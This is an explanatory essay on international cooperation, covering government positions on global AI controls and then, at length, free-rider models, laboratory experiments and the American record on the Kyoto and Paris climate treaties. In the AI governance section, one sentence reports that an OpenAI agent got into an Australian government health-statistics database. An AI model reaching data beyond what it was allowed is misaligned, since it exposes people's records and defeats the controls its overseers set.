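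China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it is not on the list of the Call for Control, which a group of mostly European leaders issued outside the UN. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together" in technology cliques that force other countries to take sides. ABC News also reported that he urged countries to promote open-source models, the Chinese approach. Russia objected on similar grounds in 2025, when its representative said the Bletchley and Paris summits did not reflect the views of all states.

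Each of these governments has declined to join a text that others considered reasonable. Britain wanted more substance, and China and Russia want a forum that includes all states. Refusal therefore does not have to come from an ideology unique to Washington. The American position is unusually broad, however, since the administration has objected to both small coalitions and the UN.

### How good is the case for declining?

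Even people who think AI is dangerous can make the strongest arguments for declining. One is that the texts are too vague to help. The 2025 Paris statement named no test, threshold or institution, and a government that signs such a text gains little and is then expected to sign the next one. This is a reasonable defense of the decision in Paris, and the British government made much the same point. It is a poor explanation of the American record as a whole, because the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which is at least as vague, and has stayed out of the Paris Call, which is more specific.

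Another argument is that countries that build little frontier AI are writing the rules for those that build most of it. The nine states behind the Paris Call bear few of the costs of complying with it, so they may ask for too much. They may also misjudge what is technically possible. But these countries are still exposed to the risks. The Center on International Cooperation notes that, on the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating its own developers. If the drafters lack technical knowledge, the American government could supply it by joining the drafting, as the White House recommends for other international bodies in the Action Plan.

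The hardest argument to answer is that an agreement would restrain honest companies more than dishonest ones, because governments cannot yet reliably check whether a foreign laboratory has run the tests it promised or trained a model in secret. American companies face scrutiny from courts, reporters and shareholders, so they might keep a commitment that a more secretive competitor ignored.

Supporters of an agreement answer that this is a reason to build a verification system. The signatories of the Call for Control want to explore one, and Amodei asked the Security Council for one. A system designed without the United States would lack the cooperation of the government with jurisdiction over the most frontier developers. Those who favor declining can reply that the United States should withhold its signature until the system exists, since the signature is its main source of leverage. The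 strength of that reply depends largely on whether the administration is working toward such a system while it waits. The testing network and the deal with China on incidents are small steps in that direction, but Kratsios's opposition to any new global governance structure seems to rule out the institution needed to run the system.

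## How does the free-rider problem work in climate agreements?

Free riding is the standard explanation of why climate treaties are hard to make and keep, though it explains little of the American record on AI so far. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s, largely with cross-border pollution in mind. They asked how many countries would join a treaty if nobody could force them to, and how much that treaty would achieve.

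### Why one country's cut helps every country

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air. A government that closes a coal plant therefore shares the benefit with the whole world, while its own citizens pay for the replacement. If a cut costs $50 a tonne and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $3 in the country that makes the cut, the world gains a net $50 from each tonne but that country loses $47. If it does nothing and other countries cut their emissions, it gets its share of the benefit for free.

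According to a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), countries that follow their own interests will protect the climate too little, but they also have a reason to create institutions that help them cooperate, because all of them could be better off if all cooperated. Within a country, a court or a tax office can make people pay for a public good, but no such authority exists above states. As the economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a state need not join a treaty, and nobody can reliably force it to comply once it has joined.

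Because no outside authority can compel countries to join or stay, a climate agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### The size of a stable agreement

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that self-enforcing agreements did little better than no cooperation at all, both in a model where countries decide once and in one where they interact repeatedly. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. The idea of stability came from research on cartels, where each firm wants the others to keep prices high while it sells for less.

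Barrett's 1994 model has few neat solutions, so he relied on simulations. He and others later developed a simpler version that gives the main result in a few lines of algebra. Kolstad reviews this version in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (2014).

In a simple model, there are N identical countries, each of which can make one cut in its emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of b. The benefit b is less than c, so a country acting alone loses by making a cut, but c is less than N times b, so the world as a whole gains from each cut. Countries first decide whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

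1. Without an agreement, a country that cuts gains b and pays c, so it loses. Nobody cuts, and every country gets 0. If all of them cut, each would get Nb − c, which is more than 0.
2. If k countries sign and all k cut, each member gets kb − c. This is worth doing only if k is at least c/b. Call the smallest whole number that meets this condition k*. Outsiders still don't cut, because b is less than c.
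3. An agreement with more than k* members falls apart. A member that leaves saves c and loses only the b from its own cut, since enough members remain for the rest to continue. It is better off by c − b.
4. An agreement with exactly k* members holds. If one leaves, too few remain for cutting to pay, so the others stop as well. The country that left gets 0, which is no better than what it had as a member.
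5. Nobody joins an agreement of k* members either, because a newcomer would pay c and gain only b.

The stable agreement therefore has k* members, where k* is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. Smaller agreements can exist, but their members make no cuts.

Suppose N is 100, b is 1 and c is 3.5. The ratio c/b is 3.5, so four countries sign. Each of them gets 4 − 3.5, or 0.5, while each of the 96 outsiders gets 4 without cutting emissions. Joining would reduce a fifth country's payoff from 4 to 1.5, so it stays out. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5, a loss of 0.5, so they would stop cutting emissions and every country's payoff would return to 0. With full cooperation, each of the 100 countries would get 96.5, for a total of 9,650. The agreement gives them a total of 386, or 4% of that amount.

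The four signatories stay because each is indispensable, not because they are more generous than the rest. The model does not predict which four countries will sign, and all four would rather be among the 96 that do not.

### Large agreements and small gains

The stable agreement is larger when a cut costs more, because more countries have to share the benefits before the cut is worthwhile. In the table, N stays at 100 and b at 1.

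| Cost of a cut (c) | Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Each country would get if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 96.5 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 51 | 49.5 |
| 95.5 | 96 | 0.5 | 96 | 4.5 |

When cutting emissions costs little compared with its benefits, full cooperation would be worth a great deal, but only four countries sign. When 96 countries sign, full cooperation would have brought each country only 4.5. An agreement keeps nearly every country in only when it achieves little more than having no agreement. Later researchers called this the paradox of cooperation. It is therefore risky to judge a treaty by how many countries join, because wide membership may mean that it requires little of value.

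The middle row is a partial exception, because its agreement has 51 signatories and still captures about half of a fairly large possible gain, nearly all of which goes to the outsiders. Kolstad likewise says that membership and gains are generally, but not always, inversely related. In one version of Barrett's 1994 model, where each extra cut costs more than the last and each tonne does the same damage, an agreement never has more than three members, however large or small the possible gain.

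### What changes when the assumptions change

The result depends on the assumptions that countries are equal, decide only once, and cannot penalize each other through trade. None of these is true of real climate talks, and relaxing some of them changes the result much more than relaxing others.

Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to damage. If one of the 100 countries in the example gained 4 from each cut instead of 1, it would cut on its own, because its gain would exceed the cost of 3.5. Kolstad finds that a country's size does not change its incentive to join, but a coalition of large countries cuts more in total than a coalition of small ones. Finus and McGinty (2015) allow for any difference in costs and benefits and conclude that such differences can help cooperation. One reason is that countries that gain a lot can pay others to take part.

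The example shows a limit of payments. The four signatories could pay a fifth country 2.5 to join, exactly what it would lose by joining. Its emissions cut would be worth 4 in total to the original four, so after the payment each would have 0.875, up from 0.5. But now none of the original four is indispensable, and each could get 4 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore conclude that payments enlarge a coalition only if countries also commit in some way to staying in. They find that with both payments and commitment, even full membership is possible.

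Countries also interact repeatedly, so they can threaten to punish a country that leaves. Suppose all 100 cut emissions every year and threaten to stop for good if anyone leaves. A country that left would gain 2.5 in the first year (99 instead of 96.5) and then lose 96.5 in every later year, so even a fairly impatient government would stay. But if a country did leave, the other 99 would do better not to carry out the threat, because each would still get 95.5 a year by continuing to cut and 0 by stopping. Barrett's repeated model allowed only punishments that countries would not want to renegotiate afterward, and with that restriction the gains were again small.

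Later research is more hopeful. Kolstad cites work in which sufficiently patient countries sustain full cooperation under a treaty that specifies credible punishments in advance. Barrett also became somewhat less pessimistic. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough.

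Trade penalties alter the problem more than repetition does. In the example, joining leaves an outsider 2.5 worse off, so a penalty above 2.5 for staying out would make joining worthwhile. But members have to impose the penalty, and a few members can't impose a large one. If each member's trade restrictions make an outsider 0.1 worse off, joining is worthwhile only once there are more than 25 members, after which every remaining country wants to join.

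Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what enough of the others are doing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to climate can at best create such a game. This is still a large improvement, because universal membership is stable once countries reach it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions in this way.

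### A laboratory test of the coalition model

Governments can't rerun a treaty under different rules, so some researchers study free-riding through experiments with students. For *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. After two practice rounds, each group played ten more, and one of those ten, drawn at random, determined what the players earned. In each round, players chose how much to give to a common fund that benefited everyone, and each additional unit cost them more than the one before. A purely selfish player would give 5 units, but the group would do best if everyone gave 50.

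In one version, players first decided whether to join a coalition whose members then had to give the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. The theory predicts a coalition of three members, and the average size was 3.50. The average contribution was 12.1 units, about the same as in groups with no coalition (12.3). The groups with no coalition gave more than theory predicts, but their contributions fell as the rounds went on. In the last five rounds, the coalition groups did slightly better.

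In another version, members had to give only half as much. In theory, this should have attracted up to six members and so raised total contributions, but membership averaged 3.22 and contributions fell to 8.5 units. This result counts against weakening a treaty's requirements to attract more members.

Letting the members set their own terms worked better. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Coalitions grew to 5.07 members on average, and contributions rose to 14.8 units. When all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum, contributions reached 22.1 units, still less than half of what would have been best for them.

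Results from students do not transfer directly to governments. Detemple and Kosfeld point out in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* that groups outside the laboratory are typically much larger than those in earlier experiments, and their title indicates that size makes it harder to set up a cooperative institution. The close match with the predicted three members is therefore good evidence that the incentives in the model are real, but weaker evidence about how many states would sign a treaty.

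### Known and unknown danger points

Each cut in emissions does a little good by itself, but climate scientists also warn of thresholds, levels of warming beyond which something large and hard to reverse happens, such as the loss of an ice sheet. The incentive to free ride is weaker near a threshold, because one country's failure to cut emissions can cause the disaster for every country, including itself.

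Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with a game played by 400 students. Ten groups of ten students played each of the game's four versions. The players did not know that the game was about climate change.

Each player had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, like cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a large sum from a separate €20 that players could not spend on chips. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

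In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. If each of the others buys 15 chips, the last player can either spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid the disaster, or save the €6 and lose €15, so buying is clearly better. A second version kept the threshold at 150, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized wheel picked the number after the players had paid. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

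| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Location of the threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, and in each of the two failures a single player gave much less than promised. All 20 groups failed when the threshold was unknown. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four only reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%.

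The collapse occurs because a player loses money by buying an expensive chip. When the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. Every chip also pays the player €0.05, so a player who buys an expensive chip for €1 gets back €0.20, while the group as a whole gets €2. The players are again in the position of a country whose cut costs c and brings it only b.

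Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, and when the loss was uncertain as well, 75% did. Groups that were uncertain about the threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same behavior in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments named a limit of 2 degrees Celsius and offered voluntary cuts that were almost certainly too small to meet it.

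Other experiments support and refine the main finding. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups also succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty hurt cooperation most when players did not know the probabilities. Real knowledge about ice sheets is closer to that condition than to a wheel with fixed odds. Early signals of willingness to contribute helped. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg later found that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than a certain width and fails when it is wider. Research that narrows the range could therefore do more for a treaty than research on how bad the damage would be. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning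 signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

The design made success easier by giving all ten players the same costs, €6 each to avoid the disaster and €15 each if it happened. Countries would still have to argue over who pays, even if scientists could tell them exactly where the danger began.

### Free riding or conflict at home?

In the coalition model and in the experiments, each country is a single decision maker with one cost and one benefit. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, by the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), argues that this leaves out the main conflict, which is between the winners and losers from climate policy inside each country. Coal companies, their workers and heavy industry could lose, while makers of clean energy and people exposed to heat or floods could gain. On this view, a government's policy depends on which side is stronger at home,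 and the actions of other governments matter much less. For example, a country may fail to cut emissions because its coal industry blocked a climate bill, even if no one involved considered free riding.

Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and judged the evidence for free riding weak compared with the theory's influence. If free riding drove policy, they reason, governments would match what other governments do, and would do little unless a treaty restrained free riders. Instead, many governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether such a treaty existed. Finland, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change. They add that much of the remaining record fits a rival theory equally well, so it can't count in favor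 of free riding.

Later work on public opinion suggests something similar. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries on how people respond to another government's climate pledge. Only unconditional pledges raised support abroad for ambitious policy, even though pledges that depend on what others do are a common remedy for free riding. The result also fits badly with the idea that people want to do less when others act. However, public opinion is only one influence on what a government does.

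In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) challenge Aklin and Mildenberger's 2020 argument against the free-rider explanation. They focus on two patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger expected free riding to produce but did not find: governments matching each other's actions, and governments failing to act without a treaty. The absence of these patterns counts against free riding only if the theory predicts them, and the standard models mostly don't.

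In the simple model above, an outsider does best by not cutting emissions, whatever other countries do, so it has no reason to match their cuts. Barrett noted in his article on the international commons that if damage per tonne rises with total emissions, a country does better by cutting less when others cut more, which is the opposite of matching. Matching does make sense when one country's efforts lower the cost of cuts elsewhere, but he adds that the problem is then no longer a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

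Free riding means doing less than would be best for everyone, but a free rider may still do something. When the first emissions cuts are cheap, a selfish country makes some on its own, just as a selfish player in the Magdeburg experiment would give 5 units when the ideal is 50.

This defense is theoretically sound, but it makes free riding harder to detect. If the theory fits countries that match, ignore or offset each other's cuts, its supporters need to name an observation that would count against it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

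The size of a country's effort is one kind of evidence that could distinguish between the two accounts. A free rider stops cutting emissions when cutting the next tonne would cost more than the country itself would gain. A small country like Finland gains very little climate benefit from its own cuts, so a substantial carbon tax there needs another explanation, such as revenue, energy security or a strong environmental movement. If policy across many countries is stricter where the coal and oil industries are politically weaker, rather than where the country is more exposed to climate damage, that would support the domestic account.

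Another way to test whether free riding explains inaction is to look at emissions cuts that pay for themselves. Ending a coal subsidy, for example, can save public money and clean the local air. Free riding gives a government no reason to refuse such a cut, though it may refuse because it fears opposition from coal miners. If countries leave many of these cuts unmade, free riding can't be the cause.

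Comparing two pollutants from the same power plants could provide evidence of free riding. Soot falls mostly on the country that produces it, while carbon dioxide affects everyone. If a government forces the plants' owners to pay for soot filters but not for carbon cuts of similar cost, how widely the benefits spread can explain the difference. The owners' political power cannot, because it is the same in both cases.

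The two explanations may also work together. The cost c that a government weighs includes the votes and donations it would lose, so domestic conflict can determine c, and the coalition model can then describe which treaties hold at that cost. The remedies still differ, because trade penalties and payments between states address free riding, while retraining miners or compensating coal regions addresses domestic conflict.

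In the coalition model, an agreement has only as many members as it needs, so the departure of an important member should lead the others to stop cutting emissions. This prediction can be checked against how other countries responded when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol and later left the Paris Agreement.

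## What happened when the United States stayed out of climate treaties?

The United States ratified the UN's 1992 climate convention, signed but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and has joined and left the 2015 Paris Agreement twice. It was the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide when it rejected Kyoto and the second largest when it left Paris, so its absence is the best available test of what a treaty loses without a very large member. Nearly every other country stayed, but the treaties achieved less than they would have with the United States.

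### The Senate's conditions

The 1992 convention set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its members decided to negotiate some, but only for industrialized countries, and American senators objected before the talks had finished. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two lead sponsors, they stated that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would:

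- set new limits for industrialized countries, unless it also set new, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or
- seriously harm the American economy.

The Senate passed the resolution by 95 votes to 0 on July 25, 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference opened. The resolution only recorded the Senate's opinion, so President Bill Clinton could still sign a treaty. But he would need the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and no senator had voted against the resolution's conditions.

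The senators objected on environmental as well as economic grounds. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015, and called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed". Emissions did shift in that direction. China's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose from 14% in 1997 to 28% in 2015, while the American share fell from 22% to 14%, according to figures in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* by Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017). But developing countries were also much poorer and had caused far less of the warming so far. Few Americans thought this justified different treatment. In a 1997 poll cited by Böhringer and Vogt in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, 70% said all countries should make the same changes, and 19% said poorer countries should carry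 less of the burden.

### Signed in 1998, rejected in 2001

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 with binding targets only for industrialized countries, so it did not meet the Senate's first condition. It required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would not implement the treaty. Because the United States had never ratified it, no notice period applied.

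Böhringer and Vogt argue that the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of what it would have cost voters. The American economy was growing, so the target of 7% below 1990 emissions meant a cut of about 31% from the level forecast for 2010. In their model, this would have cost each American $92 a year, compared with $23 for each person in western Europe. Later changes to the treaty lowered the American cost to $49. They had no good estimate of what Americans were willing to pay, so they used a Swiss survey, which gave about $17 a person. They reasoned that Americans would not pay nearly three times as much.

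This last step is weak. Pickering and colleagues note that in most polls between 2001 and 2004, a majority of Americans favored taking part in Kyoto, although people may support a treaty in a poll without accepting its costs. The unanimous Senate vote is stronger evidence that ratification had no chance under either party.

### How the rejection changed Kyoto

The American exit gave other reluctant countries more bargaining power. Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of the industrialized group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In Böhringer and Vogt's data, the United States had produced 33% of those emissions, so the treaty would fail if countries responsible for more than another 12% stayed out. The former Soviet Union, mainly Russia, accounted for 25%. Russia could therefore block the treaty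 by itself, and Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand could block it together.

These countries used their bargaining position in talks in Bonn and Marrakech later in 2001. The European Union wanted to save the treaty, so it gave way on two points it had long resisted. It accepted generous credit for "sinks", the forests and farm soils that absorb carbon, and unrestricted trade in emission permits. Unrestricted trade mattered because of Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had fallen so far in the 1990s that the targets for the former Soviet Union were about 45% above its forecast emissions for 2010. A country that bought these surplus permits, known as "hot air", could meet its own target without any country cutting emissions.

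The table gives the modeled change in world emissions in 2010, compared with a forecast without the treaty.

| Version of Kyoto | Change in world emissions |
|---|---|
| Original targets, United States in | −9.6% |
| Original targets, United States out | −2.8% |
| United States out, credits for sinks | −2.3% |
| United States out, credits for sinks and free permit trade | −0.7% |

By this estimate, the American exit alone removed about 70% of Kyoto's effect, and the concessions removed most of the rest. Even with American participation, the concessions would have reduced the cut to 4.4%, less than half of the original. Countries had argued over sinks and permit trading well before March 2001, so they might have loosened the rules somewhat anyway.

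Other modelers reached similar results. Böhringer (2002), in *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn*, found that the American withdrawal and the Bonn changes together left emissions under the treaty at business-as-usual levels. If the United States had stayed in, the treaty would have cut emissions substantially even with the Bonn changes, at a fairly small cost to rich countries. *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation* (2002) also attributes by far the largest loss of effectiveness to the withdrawal. In an earlier version of *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn*, Böhringer (2001) called Kyoto a symbolic treaty but thought it might make later commitments easier.

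All of these studies are forecasts that depend on what economists in 2001 expected emissions to be in 2010. Böhringer and Vogt reran their model 1,000 times with different assumptions about how firms and consumers respond to prices, and the final cut nearly always stayed between 0.6% and 0.8%. The result is therefore robust to those assumptions, but errors in the growth forecast could still change it.

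Kyoto took effect in 2005 with nearly all of its other parties, yet on these estimates they had agreed to do little more than they would have done without it. This outcome is closer to the coalition model than the treaty's membership alone would indicate, although the cause was different. In the model, the remaining members stop cutting emissions because it is no longer in their interest, whereas in Bonn and Marrakech a few of them obtained easier terms because the treaty could not take effect without them.

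### Leakage

A treaty with missing members also loses some of what its members achieve, because part of the restricted activity moves to places where the restriction does not apply. Economists call this leakage and express it as a rate. If members cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 million tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 15%. Above 100%, the members' cuts would increase world emissions.

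Emissions leak from treaty members to other countries mainly in two ways. Climate policy makes steel or cement more expensive to produce in member countries, so factories elsewhere gain customers and firms may invest there instead. Members also burn less coal and oil, which lowers the world price and encourages other countries to burn more. Leakage can be negative, meaning that emissions outside the treaty fall, when clean technology developed by members spreads to other countries.

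Estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, vary widely. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes two models of the Kyoto Protocol that put leakage at about 11%, with ranges between 5% and 17%. A third model gave 25% to 130%, because it assumed that steel from different countries is perfectly interchangeable and that large plants have a cost advantage. The panel considered such high rates unlikely. Transport costs favor local producers, governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to move, and those industries produced only 15% to 20% of rich countries' carbon dioxide.

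Branger and Quirion later collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. The typical range was 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The newest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers policies that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Estimates from the modeling studies it reviews range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Studies of what happened after such policies began find that some investment moved abroad from Europe, but they disagree about whether trade in goods shifted.

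Chen and colleagues find that when a policy covers another 10 percentage points of world emissions, the estimated leakage rate is nearly 5 percentage points lower. If that relationship holds, losing a country with 22% of world emissions, the American share in 1997, would raise the leakage rate by roughly 10 points. This is a rough guide because it comes from comparing models, not from observing what happens when a country leaves. In one model they cite, trade-related leakage from European policy falls from 28% to 3% if China joins.

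### What countries with Kyoto targets achieved

*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) examines what happened after countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol, using data from 1995 to 2007 on 40 countries that produce about 80% of the world's emissions. It compares each country's domestic emissions with its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. If a country closes a steel mill and buys the same steel from China, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint does not.

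Simply comparing countries with and without Kyoto targets could mislead, because countries that were already cutting emissions may have been more willing to accept a target. The researchers used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for having a Kyoto target. Countries that joined the court were also more likely to take on Kyoto targets, and a war crimes court has no obvious way to affect a country's emissions. Differences in emissions between members and non-members are therefore more likely to come from Kyoto itself.

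They found that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7% on average but did not change its carbon footprint. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions. Simpler accounting also suggests that imports offset domestic cuts. Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* reports that Europe's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6% between 1990 and 2008, but by only 1% when emissions from traded goods are counted.

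If the footprint did not change, leakage was close to 100%, far above most model estimates. Timing may explain part of the gap. Most of the countries with targets ratified Kyoto in 2002, just as China was entering the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its exports were rising quickly. The method should remove effects that were equal across all countries, but not a rise in Chinese imports that happened to be larger in Kyoto countries. The data also end before 2008, when the targets began to apply. The finding that countries with targets made some cuts at home seems more secure than the finding that trade cancelled all of them. In either case, much of the leakage went to developing countries without targets, so it supports the first Byrd-Hagel condition as well as the case against American absence.

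### An agreement that a president could join alone

After Kyoto, negotiators tried to write a treaty that would not depend on the Senate. The Paris Agreement legally requires each government to prepare and report its own target, and to submit a new one every five years, but not to reach it. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, whereas Kyoto's targets were obligations of result. A committee helps countries that fall behind but cannot punish them. Because the agreement added no binding limit on American emissions, President Barack Obama could join by executive action, over the objections of Republican senators.

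His successors could leave just as easily.

| Treaty | American step | Date of step | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Ratified, with Senate consent | 1992 | 1994 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed, never ratified | 1998 | Never |
| Paris Agreement | Joined | 2016 | November 4, 2016 |
| Paris Agreement | Gave notice of first withdrawal | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | Rejoined | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 |
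| Paris Agreement | Gave notice of second withdrawal | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
| Climate convention | Gave notice of withdrawal | February 27, 2026 | February 27, 2027 |

Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but no country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and leaving then took another year. The United States was therefore outside for only 107 days before it rejoined under Joe Biden. The three-year rule no longer applied in 2025. The United Nations' depositary notice *United States of America* (2025) gives January 27, 2026 as the date the second withdrawal takes effect. According to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*, the withdrawal makes the United States one of only four countries outside the agreement, with Iran, Libya and Yemen.

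On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organizations and treaties, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the UN's climate science panel, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The UN's depositary notice *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal from the convention to February 27, 2026, with effect a year later, so the United States is still a party in December 2026. No country had left the convention before, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026).

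Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. Whether that requires a new two-thirds vote in the Senate is disputed. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the withdrawal unlawful, believes the next president could reverse it but warns that a new Senate vote would be almost impossible to win.

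### What Paris loses without the United States

*The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2024) estimates that the agreement would cut world emissions by 38% less without the United States. The loss of the American target accounts for 31.8 percentage points of this, and leakage to the United States for the other 6.4. If China were the absent country, the loss would be 24%, about half of it from leakage.

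China's withdrawal would have a smaller direct effect than that of the United States, even though China emits more, because China pledged a much smaller cut. In *Trade, Fossil Fuel Supply, and Leakage*, an early draft from 2018, Larch and Wanner calculated that the American pledge required emissions 20% below the forecast for 2030, while the Chinese pledge required only about 3%.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every other country meets its target and that the United States has no climate policy at all. If American states and companies keep cutting emissions, the true loss is smaller. Larch and Wanner also find that most countries gain from the agreement and would gain very little more by staying out, which is one reason to expect few to follow the United States.

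### Did other countries follow?

Withdrawals from treaties are rare but can come in clusters. Pickering and colleagues cite a study of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, in which only 3.5% had lost any members. Those treaties had lost eight members on average.

After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia used the American absence as one of its main arguments for not ratifying, and did not ratify until 2007. Canada ratified but withdrew in 2011, partly because the United States was outside the treaty and China had no target. Canada was also going to miss its own target, which gave it a reason to leave unrelated to the United States. Russia ratified after winning easier terms and European support for its entry into the WTO.

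The American decision also provoked some countries to act. Most observers expected the talks in Bonn to fail, but The National Interest's *Bonn Voyage* argues that Bush's abrupt rejection of Kyoto united other governments behind the treaty. The EU and most of the remaining parties went on to meet their targets, though none of them raised a target to make up for the missing American cuts.

No other country followed the United States when it announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The other 19 members of the G20 declared the agreement "irreversible", including Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which had reportedly had doubts. India's prime minister promised to go beyond the agreement, while EU officials declined to raise their target to fill the gap left by the United States. Only Turkey openly suggested that it might not ratify, and its president gave the loss of American climate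 funding as a reason. Turkey ratified in 2021 and hosted the annual UN climate conference in November 2026.

The second withdrawal has not led many other countries to leave either. Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, has remained a party. But as Avramow (2026) reports in *Falta de ambición*, its government filed its new climate commitments two years late and loosened the limit on emissions. It might well have done so even without the American example.

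### Survival and ambition

This record can be read as showing that climate treaties can function without the United States. Kyoto took effect, almost every country has stayed in the Paris Agreement, and cheap renewable energy gives governments reasons to cut emissions whatever other countries do. Pickering and colleagues note that by 2017 China and India were already on course to exceed their pledges because they wanted cleaner air and secure energy supplies.

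The treaties may instead have survived because they came to require less. A government that stays in the Paris Agreement keeps its reputation and faces no penalty for missing its target, so continued membership is weak evidence of effort. Pickering and colleagues predicted in 2017 that reluctant countries would stay in the agreement but do less. They were especially concerned about money, because many developing countries had made part of their targets conditional on foreign funding, and the United States was withdrawing its share.

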